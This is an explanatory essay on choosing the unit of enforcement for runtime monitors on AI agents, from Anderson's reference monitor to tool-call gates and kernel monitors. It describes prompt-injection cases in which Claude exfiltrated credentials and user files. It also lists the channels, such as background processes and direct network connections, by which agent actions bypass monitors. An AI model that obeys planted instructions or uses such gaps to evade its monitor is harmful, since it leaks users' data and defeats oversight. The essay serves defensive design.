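# Choosing the unit of enforcement for runtime policies on autonomous agents

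## What is a unit of enforcement, and what must a monitor guarantee?

A runtime policy for an AI agent is a rule on what the agent may do, which a separate program, the monitor, applies while the agent works. The rule might forbid the agent to delete anything outside its project folder, or to send customer records to an outside address. The unit of enforcement is what the monitor applies the rule to. It could be each request the agent makes, each file the operating system opens, the data as they move, or everything the agent has done since it started. The choice affects which harmful actions the monitor can catch and how much useful work it blocks. The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. Designers of agent monitors still try to meet the requirements that engineers wrote down then.

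### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or send a message. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by selecting and taking actions in software over many steps. The *harness* is the program around the model that makes this possible. It passes the model its context, runs the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and controls when the run stops. Practitioners define the term differently. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense, which includes the scaffolding, is enough for questions of security because the model and the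 harness only act together.

A *tool call* is a structured request by the model, with a name and arguments, that the harness carries out. Examples are reading a file, with the file's path as the argument, and running a shell command, with the command as the argument. A monitor can tell roughly what a file read will do from the path, but a shell command can start a script that reads and sends data in ways the command itself may not show.

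A *sandbox* limits what the programs inside it can reach, whatever they attempt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Programs inside it can read files but write only within the project folder, and they have no network access by default. Anthropic added the sandbox after finding that human approval was a weak safeguard, since users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

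Programs access files and networks by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request is a *system call*, which the Linux manual pages' *syscalls(2)* entry describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programmers rarely write system calls themselves because library functions issue them, so one tool call that runs a script can trigger hundreds of system calls that don't appear in the tool call's arguments.

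A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent calls to handle part of a task. It has its own model and instructions, reasons independently, and returns a result that the calling agent can use without access to the reasoning behind it. Hugging Face distinguishes sub-agents from tools by this independence. A tool is a function call, whereas a sub-agent can use its own tools and call further sub-agents.

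*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the indirect form "agent hijacking", where the attacker hides instructions in data the agent may read. The text can also come through the user. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor therefore cannot assume that a request from the model reflects what the user wants.

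### Anderson's three requirements

The Air Force worried in 1972 about a user with legitimate access to a shared machine who could write and run programs of his own choosing. That is also a fair description of an agent with a shell. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building secure systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference that any program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson called the hardware and software that put this idea into practice the "reference validation mechanism", and set three requirements for it:

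- It "must be tamper proof".
- It "must always be invoked".
- It "must be small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and someone must be able to assure that those tests are complete.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, considered the need for tamper-proofing obvious, because a mechanism that a program can alter protects nothing. The mechanism must also always be invoked, because if checking stops for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small enough to analyse. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to be tested "exhaustively if necessary". It is the system's security, so there is no basis for certifying the system unless somebody establishes that the mechanism works correctly in every case.

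Anderson's example of a failed reference monitor is the Honeywell HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs needed the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. If the supervisor is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism comes to 200,000–300,000 instructions, including supporting software, which is too many for anyone to analyse completely. Test teams had also broken into the system several times, which showed that it was not tamper-proof.

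Anyone who builds a monitor for agents faces the same tradeoff. Extending the monitor to cover every action makes it larger and harder to verify, but any program left unchecked becomes part of the *trusted base*, all the hardware and software that must be correct for the policy to hold.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protection. One is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Authority may have changed since that check, which is one route to the flaw now known as TOCTOU (time-of-check to time-of-use).

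Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that a mistake that opens an unwanted path of access does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper access. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which is possible only if the design is small. Their list also includes *fail-safe defaults*, under which the system refuses whatever no rule permits, and *least privilege*, under which each program gets only the rights its job needs. They did not regard any of these principles as absolute, but they treated a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason for careful review.

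Recent work on agents adopts these requirements almost unchanged. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which presents a monitor for agent actions, uses Anderson's criteria and claims no novelty in either the principles or their application. But the assumptions behind the criteria have become harder to satisfy. Anderson assumed that the system had positively identified every user, that someone guarded the machine and its communication lines, and that the hardware worked. The first assumption is doubtful for an agent, because it typically runs under its user's account, while the instruction behind a given request may have come from a web page. A monitor can also meet all three requirements and still enforce a policy that permits harm.

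### The four parts of a unit

The *unit of enforcement* is what one policy decision covers. A full description of it names the event that triggers the check, the history the check may consult, when the decision takes effect, and the party to which the monitor attributes the action. Anderson could take all four for granted. The monitor checked each reference a program made against a list, regardless of what the program had done before. It decided before the reference went through, and it relied on the authority of the user on whose behalf the program ran. With agents, each of these is a separate design choice.

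The event can be large or small. When an agent uploads a file with curl, a common command-line program for network transfers, the harness handles one tool call, while the kernel handles a series of system calls that open the file, read it, connect to a server and send data. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that translates such a series back into one abstract action, the upload of a named file to a named site. What a policy can test depends on which of these three descriptions it uses. An event triggers a check only if it passes an *enforcement point*, a place in the system where something can inspect the action and stop it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) count 15 paths by which an agent's actions can reach the world, only one of which is the tool server behind a gateway.

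History matters because some rules can't be checked by looking at a single event. A monitor can enforce "Never edit this folder" by checking each event separately, but to enforce "Run tests before commit" it needs a record of what happened before the commit. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes enforcement inside the operating system, tests 38 rules from 15 code repositories, 20 of them about single events and 18 about relations between events. (The sample was meant to cover both kinds, so the split doesn't show how common each is in practice.) The monitor may use the whole *trace*, the ordered record of what the agent has done so far in the run, or only a summary of it. The system in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) uses a very small summary: it records how sensitive the session has become, never lowers that level, and checks it before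 each tool call.

The timing of a monitor's decision is easy to overlook, but it matters because a model may propose an action some time before the action has an *effect*, a change outside the agent such as a written file or a payment. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under a single approval, which the owner then revokes. The software has not changed, so a check of its version still passes and the service deploys it. Santos-Grueiro calls the last point at which the system can withhold an effect the "commit boundary", or *commit point*. A monitor can decide when the model proposes the action, hold the effect back and decide at the commit point, as *Kairos* (2026) proposes, or approve a whole plan before the first step.

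The remaining element is the party, which Saltzer and Schroeder called the "principal", the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore "the unit of accountability in a computer system". For Anderson this was the user. For an agent it could be the user, the agent, one particular sub-agent or one session, and the choice can change the verdict. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) contains a case study with several agents that monitor drug safety. An agent that requests drug-label data from the US Food and Drug Administration must work for an authenticated user with the right role, and must also have a supervisor's approval that holds only for that instance of the agent. Every delegation starts a new session and so needs new approval, which led to 40 blocks in the trials. If the approval had belonged to the user, one approval might have covered all the sessions. But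 a looser rule of that kind risks creating a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### The inventory scenario and seven candidate units

Sistla and colleagues give an example simple enough to state at any unit of enforcement. A company keeps an inventory of its servers in a confidential file. Its agent may read the file for local checks and may upload a status report to an outside site, in this case GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company.

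The agent then issues three commands, which upload the status report, copy the inventory over it, and upload the status report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor must allow the first and refuse the second, even if the agent first moves the inventory through a temporary file or two.

The problem is older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a warehouse system whose inventory reports must not leave the company. They called keeping control over information after a program has rightfully received it "putting strings on information", and found that systems that did so were rare and incomplete. One of the few, ADEPT, tracked the classification of every input to a file and marked the output with the highest one. Such a mark is a *security label*. It records how secret or trustworthy data are, and copies of the data inherit it.

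Something close to this scenario has also happened in a shipped product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, ran in a virtual machine whose network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token.

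The user in this scenario has not said how much a status report may reveal about the inventory. A report that reads "all servers passed" depends on the inventory, since the agent had to read the file to find out, but the user presumably wants it sent. A report that lists the servers by name is clearly forbidden. Any version of the rule has to set a limit somewhere between the two.

The table gives seven candidate units, with the scenario's rule in the form it might take at each.

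| Unit | What one decision covers | The scenario's rule at that unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One request by the model, with its name and arguments, before the harness runs it | Allow an upload to the outside site if the file argument names the status report; refuse it if the argument names the inventory. |
| System operation | One request from a process to the kernel, such as opening a file or a connection | A process that has opened the inventory may not connect to the outside site, and neither may its child processes. |
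| Data value | One piece of data and its security label, whenever a program copies or sends it | The inventory and every copy of it carry the label "confidential"; nothing with that label may go to the outside site. |
| Plan | The whole series of steps the agent intends, before the first one runs | Approve the plan only if no upload step takes its input, directly or through other steps, from the inventory. |
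| Run | Everything the agent has done since it started | Once the agent has read the inventory, refuse all uploads until the run ends. |
| Committed effect | One change outside the agent, at the last moment the system can withhold it | Release the upload only if the exact content about to leave holds nothing from the inventory and the user's permission still stands. |
| Delegation chain | One action, together with the line of agents that handed the task down | A sub-agent may upload the report only if the user's permission extends to it through every agent above it, and none of them has passed it inventory data. |

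The seven rows address four different questions, so they don't form a single scale. Tool call and system operation specify which event triggers the check. Data value and run concern the history, kept either as labels on the data or as a record of the session. Plan and committed effect mainly specify when the check happens, and delegation chain specifies the party. A real monitor has to settle all four questions, so it usually draws on more than one row.

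The monitor that Sistla and colleagues built uses several units of enforcement. It runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system and watches the system calls to work out which data went where and update the labels. It keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests only if the policy allows every action it has inferred. In the scenario, it lets the agent copy the inventory over the report, because no rule in their simplified policy covers copying and the default is to allow. The report then carries the inventory's label, so the monitor refuses the upload that follows.

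## Which policies can a monitor enforce, given what it can see and do?

Sistla and colleagues' monitor can tell the two uploads of the status report apart only because it records the copy in between. More generally, what a monitor can observe, remember and stop limits the policies it can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the basic result, which describes what a monitor can achieve if it can only watch a program and halt it.

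### Violations that show in a finite trace

A monitor of this kind checks a program's steps one at a time and halts the program if the next step would break the policy. Anderson's reference monitor is an example, and so are firewalls. The monitor knows the steps so far and the step about to happen. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider derived three conditions from this:

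- The policy must judge each run by itself, so that a system complies exactly when every one of its runs does.
- Once a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to halt it at some definite point.

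A policy that meets all three is a *safety property*, which is narrower than "safety" in ordinary use and means only that some identifiable bad thing never happens. "Never write outside the project folder" is a safety property, since a forbidden write shows in the trace as soon as the agent attempts it. "Tell the user when the job is done" isn't one, because if the message is missing from a trace, it could still come later. Adding a limit, such as "within ten steps of finishing", makes it a safety property. A monitor can then halt an agent that is about to take an eleventh step without having sent the message, but it still can't make the agent send it. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may do nothing.

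The result is an upper bound. A halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them.

### No send after a file read

A *security automaton* expresses a safety property in a form that a monitor can run. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of events it recognises, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and event. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and passes it each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the monitor lets the program continue; otherwise, it halts the program.

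Schneider illustrates this with a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Two states are enough:

| State | Next step is a file read | Next step is a send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow; move to "file read" | Allow; stay | Allow; stay |
| File read | Allow; stay | No transition: halt | Allow; stay |

Suppose an agent sends a message, reads a file, does some arithmetic and sends another message. The automaton allows the first message and stays in its starting state. The read moves it to "file read", and the arithmetic leaves it there. That state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the agent at the second message. No transition leads back to the start, so one read rules out sending for the rest of the run.

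A check that ignores earlier steps, such as a fixed list of permitted tool calls, is an automaton with one state. It always treats the same event the same way, but this policy requires allowing a send before any read and refusing it afterward. Allowing every send would let violations through, and refusing every send would also stop an agent that has read nothing. Refusing all reads would prevent violations too, but it would also block reads that the policy permits. Inspecting the arguments more closely does not help, because the two uploads in the inventory scenario have identical arguments.

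The two-state automaton has enough memory to enforce Schneider's policy, but it is too strict for the inventory. After a local check of the inventory, it would block even a harmless report. If its events are system calls, it would also block the first upload, because the upload command reads the report before connecting to the server.

Narrowing "file read" to reads of the inventory gives the right answers for the three commands in the scenario, because the copy has to read the inventory, but it still blocks a clean report after a local check. A better automaton would track the set of files that hold inventory data, adding a file when the agent copies inventory data into it and refusing uploads of any file in the set. With *n* files this takes up to 2ⁿ states, so in practice one stores the set as a variable, which amounts to labeling the data. This is still a security automaton, and it enforces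 a safety property about copying. It is harder to determine whether text the agent writes itself reveals something about the inventory.

### Why exact information flow is out of reach

A report reveals something about the inventory if a different inventory would have led to a different report. Checking this requires comparing the actual run with runs that never took place, which a monitor cannot observe.

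Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If we remove every run except those that output the secret, the remaining system always reveals the bit and violates the policy, even though each of its runs was also a run of the compliant system. Removing runs could not cause a violation if the policy judged runs one by one, so the policy is not a safety property, and no halting monitor can enforce exactly this policy. Clarkson and Schneider call policies on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*.

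The same difficulty arises with an ordinary office agent. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run a busy block is a routine meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run the same block is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer is improper. Only the comparison shows that the offer varied with the secret. Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on any two runs *t* and *t′*:

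if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

Here "low" is the declared purpose and any other input that isn't secret, "hi" is the sensitive material, and D is the part of that material the agent may reveal. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the aspects of it that matter to the policy. For the inventory, D could be the answer to "did every server pass?" Any two inventories on which every server passes must then lead to the same report. Pandey and colleagues expect that choosing D will take substantial human judgement in realistic workflows.

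They prove that a monitor that looks at single runs and never raises a false alarm catches no violations of this rule. Any run agrees with itself, so every run satisfies the rule when taken alone, and flagging it is a false alarm. This holds however capable the monitor is. Pandey and colleagues showed the scheduling runs step by step to nine judge models, which are language models that decide whether a proposed action may proceed. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, compared with one for a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

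In 80 scheduling episodes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never leaked in this way, because the hidden reason never affected its offer.

Schneider pointed out that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. "No send after a file read" is one such policy, because an agent that never sends after reading can't send what it has read. The monitor also stops some harmless runs, and how many depends heavily on the task. Sistla and colleagues assume that whatever a script writes depends on every file it read earlier, even when it doesn't. On two sets of coding tasks, their monitor stopped every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. A comparable rule would make the scheduling assistant unusable, because the assistant has to read the calendar before it can propose anything. It would be better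 to give the assistant only the free and busy times, so that the reasons for the busy times can't influence its offers. Pandey and colleagues treat this as prevention, since it changes what the agent knows rather than changing the monitor.

### Monitors that withhold and insert actions

A monitor can do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models a monitor that edits the stream of actions between a program and the outside world. It can suppress an action and let the program carry on, or insert an action the program never requested. The paper requires monitors to be sound, meaning that everything they let out complies with the policy, and transparent, meaning that they leave the meaning of compliant runs unchanged. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could trivially enforce any policy that permits doing nothing by letting nothing out.

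An *edit automaton* gains its power from combining suppression and insertion. It suppresses actions while letting the program continue as if they had happened, then inserts them once the sequence turns out to be valid. Databases similarly hold back a transaction's changes until it is complete. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing is allowed. Under a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid point. Renewal properties include every safety property, as well as policies that tolerate a temporary violation.

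*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" to distinguish edit automata from the gates common in agent systems, which must allow or refuse each action as it comes up. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. If a gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may break a run that would have complied. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

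The extra power depends on whether the monitor can convincingly pretend to carry out an action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the recipient's reply, and then decide whether to send it. This is a serious restriction for agents, which choose each step based on earlier results. A monitor can stage a file write and show the agent the staged version, but it can't do the same with a question to a colleague.

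Most agent monitors refuse individual actions and let the agent continue, rather than halting or editing the run. In Schneider's framework, letting a monitor notify the program instead of halting it doesn't change which policies the monitor can enforce. But it can change how often a fallible check fails, because a refused agent may try something else. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that relied on a small judge model. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. In a larger set of 949 episodes, the same gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

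### Actions a monitor can only observe

Halting works only if the monitor can stop the event that completes the violation. Schneider noticed that halting therefore cannot enforce real-time deadlines, because no monitor can stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe.

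They compare two policies. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can only observe failures and clock ticks, but it can prevent logins, so it refuses them until enough ticks have passed. The other policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A clock tick completes any violation of this policy, so the monitor can record the violation but can't prevent it, even though the policy is a safety property. The monitor could refuse all requests as a precaution, but that would block requests the system would have served on time.

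Basin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a monitor to be able to enforce a policy. The policy must permit the empty trace, and a program must be able to decide whether a partial trace can still belong to a compliant run. Every violating trace must also contain an event that the monitor can prevent and after which no continuation complies. An algorithm can check these conditions before deployment for policies written as finite-state automata, but no algorithm can do so for automata with an unbounded stack.

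An agent monitor can observe a user withdrawing permission but cannot prevent it. The monitor can still enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", because it can prevent the sends, but it cannot enforce "answer every customer within an hour". Whether a monitor can prevent an action or only observe it also depends on where the monitor runs. A monitor in the kernel can prevent a script from opening a network connection, but one that reads the logs afterwards can only observe that the script opened it.

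### What this requires of a unit

A policy can refer only to events that its unit of enforcement makes visible. Schneider's automaton enforces "no send after a file read" only if every way of sending a message counts as a send, and he warned that some ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A tool-call monitor that recognises the email tool, but not a script that opens a connection, enforces a weaker rule than its author intended. Monitoring system calls instead catches more of these routes, but Schneider considered the operating system's terms a coarse basis for policy that often forces designers to approximate what they want.

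Memory is a milder constraint in principle. Some safety properties need storage that grows without limit, but Schneider saw no sign that real policies do. Typical rules for agents need little memory. A daily spending limit requires a running total for each recipient. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's typical obligation as a rule that an irreversible action on an object needs prior approval for that object. Enforcing this rule takes a list of approved objects. However, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the guarantees of current runtime monitors cover only one step or a short stretch of steps. Memory also brings a new weakness, because an attacker may be able to write part of the trace that a policy consults.

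No single unit has to enforce every policy. Schneider showed that several halting monitors running in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a step goes ahead only if all of them allow it. Sistla and colleagues offer the same operation inside one policy, with a computer-checked proof that no other rule can override a refusal by a required part. Adding a monitor therefore never loosens the overall policy, although it adds its own false alarms.

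But a conjunction of policies can't relate two events if none of the individual policies does. Suppose a gateway checks file reads, a network filter checks sends, and neither shares its record with the other. The gateway must allow reads and the filter must allow sends, because each is harmless alone. Together they allow a read followed by a send, which Schneider's two-state policy forbids. To enforce that policy, one of them must receive both kinds of event, or the gateway must notify the filter when a read has taken place.

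## Where must the check sit to see every consequential action?

The simplest way to let one monitor see both file reads and network sends is to put it at a single point that every action must pass through. Most builders of agent monitors put that point at the tool call, after the model makes its request and before the harness carries it out. A few put it in the operating system, where fewer actions can bypass the monitor but the monitor has much less information about what each action is for.

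### Rules on names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking tool calls. It claims that all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through these calls. It also points out that a tool call, unlike the model's reasoning, has a fixed structure of a tool name and typed arguments, so an ordinary program can compare it with a rule and reach the same verdict every time.

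A Progent rule names one tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow the Slack messaging tool only when the recipient is "alice". The monitor checks forbid rules first, then allow rules, and refuses any call that matches neither, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. When it refuses a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user to decide, or return an explanation to the agent. It normally returns the explanation so that an agent misled by a prompt injection can still finish the user's task.

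Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to Slack, so the drafting model proposes also allowing the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to an outsider. The drafting model reads this text too, and may propose allowing the tool that sends email.

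Progent guards against this by comparing the old policy with the new one. If A(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only when

A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once. Any update that would allow even one new call needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions therefore cannot expand, whatever the drafting model's input contains.

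Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the model that drafted the policies, and the test setup automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which measures how well GPT-4o drafts rules. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which GPT-4o drafted before it had read anything untrusted. That policy alone, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6%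 of updates were expansions that needed a decision.

A good part of Progent's benefit comes from checking the arguments of each tool call. A coarser defence in the same comparison keeps only the tools that a task needs. It let more attacks through and blocked more useful work, because it must either remove a tool the task needs or allow that tool with any arguments. Progent still can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as text that steers the agent towards one seller's product among several valid choices.

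In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), people write the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and ask the user if not. Other responses stop the run, take a preset action or make the model reconsider. Evaluating a rule takes one to three milliseconds, while an average run of the paper's coding agent takes 25 seconds. In simulated household work, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in ten categories, but success at harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

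The coding agent is a harder case because its tool is a Python interpreter, so the "typed argument" is an entire program. To recognise a program that fetches an untrusted web page and prints it, the rule searches the source code for an address outside an approved list and for an output command. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that following the data through the program would be more accurate, but report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. By their counts for each risk category, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 that passed, 58 belong to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw that the prompt asked for, and excluding those brings the rate to 91%. But they wrote the rules for the same kinds of prompt that they then tested, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on unfamiliar code. Rules that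 a language model drafted from a tenth of the cases caught 87.26% of the rest, and some of the misses involved sensitive files that the examples had not listed.

A tool-call check can add little delay even when it inspects a lot of text. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a firewall that extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues had put together themselves, and it wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries with an "or" in their conditions. The firewall covers only calls made through the software libraries that it modifies, so it does not check requests that a program sends directly to a service.

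### Gates that raise task success

A monitor usually reduces the amount of useful work an agent completes, but it can also increase it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark that requires agents to follow a written company policy. The booking tools accept any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. When the agent cancels a booking that doesn't qualify, the tool reports success and the database ends up wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

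Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools. A gate is a short deterministic function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or refuses it with a reason. One gate checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, based on the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and the segments already flown. The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials, and from 30.8% to 43.1% over 750 further trials with new random seeds. The estimated chance that the agent solves a task in five out of five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

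Nearly all of this came from the cancellation gate. It refused 161 calls in the audit, all correctly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, only two of them correctly. In the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools enforce their own rules, gates brought no gain: success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance. The gates help where they supply a rule that the tool lacks. The size of the effect is uncertain because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, and because the reason given with each refusal also tells the agent how to do better. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a smaller experiment that they did not repeat.

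These gates depend on information that exists only at the application level. A cancellation request on its own doesn't show whether the booking qualifies. In one task, the user lies about the facts to get a cancellation. The agent got this task right in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking itself rather than relying on the user's account.

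### Fifteen channels, eight placements

In AgentDojo and the airline benchmark, the agent can do little except through named tools, so it is nearly true that every effect passes through a tool call. This is much less true of an agent that can run programs. Even Progent has a gap of this kind. Shi and colleagues note that when it runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, it can't protect tools built into the agent.

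Toyoda and colleagues set out to measure such gaps. Their 15 channels fall into a few classes:

- **Tool servers.** The harness can call a remote server or use either of two kinds of connection to a local one, and one tool can call another server in turn.
- **The harness's own process.** Some tools only compute in memory. Others read and write files or open connections directly.
- **Other processes.** A call can start a child process that ends with it or one that keeps running in the background, and it can leave a job with a scheduler.
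- **The network.** A program can connect to the outside directly or through an intermediary on the same machine.
- **Everything else.** The harness can hand work to a sub-agent, act on the model's text without any tool call, or use a tool server's other functions, and a tool server can send requests back to the harness.

They then worked out which channels cross the monitor at each of eight placements. Some answers depend on how the operator has set up the system. For example, a call from one tool to another server passes through the gateway only if the first tool sends it that way.

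| Placement | What the monitor can inspect | Channels always checked | Channels that depend on the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway to remote tool servers | The content of requests sent through it | 1 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | The same | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway to all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | The same | 3 | 4 |
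| The harness's own permission chain | Tool name, arguments, session context | 5 | 1 |
| Permission chain plus gateway | Both of the above | 5 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | Argument values | 5 | 1 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses, process history | 13 | 1 |

A check placed anywhere above the kernel misses five channels: the harness's direct operations, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Each takes effect without a new request to the gateway or the harness's permission check. A kernel monitor covers four of the five, and it covers scheduled jobs if their eventual execution reaches a point it watches. Among all channels, it entirely misses only tools that compute in the harness's memory, which change nothing outside the process.

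The classification is debatable in places. Its example of a direct operation is Claude Code's built-in file tools, but the model issues a tool call to use them, and a permission chain could inspect that call before the operation starts. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list carefully, in discussion with two AI models that proposed and criticised candidates, but there is no proof that it is complete.

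To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with real software, including Microsoft's agent governance toolkit as the gateway and ActPlane as the kernel monitor. Their program, guardscope, replays the same 15 actions each time, without a model. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares this record with the monitor's log. An action counts as "checked" if it crossed the enforcement point, "prevented" if something outside the policy stopped it, such as a network block, and "bypassed" if it took effect without crossing the enforcement point.

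With the permission chain and the gateway together, the monitor checked all seven tool calls in the workload. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened direct connections and read credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, which runs in the kernel, checked seven of those eight and stopped one of them. It missed all seven tool calls and one network transmission of a type that its developers list as a known gap. A kernel monitor covers only the operations to which someone has attached a check, so ActPlane missed eight of the 15 actions even though the kernel position should in principle cover nearly everything.

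These runs exercised only four of the 15 channels, so most of the table is based on reasoning about the designs. "Checked" means only that the action crossed a point where a policy could have stopped it, and a bad policy may still have let it through. Toyoda and colleagues count a child process as checked when the harness inspected the call that started it, even though that call may show little of what the process does afterward.

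### Rules that the kernel enforces for the agent

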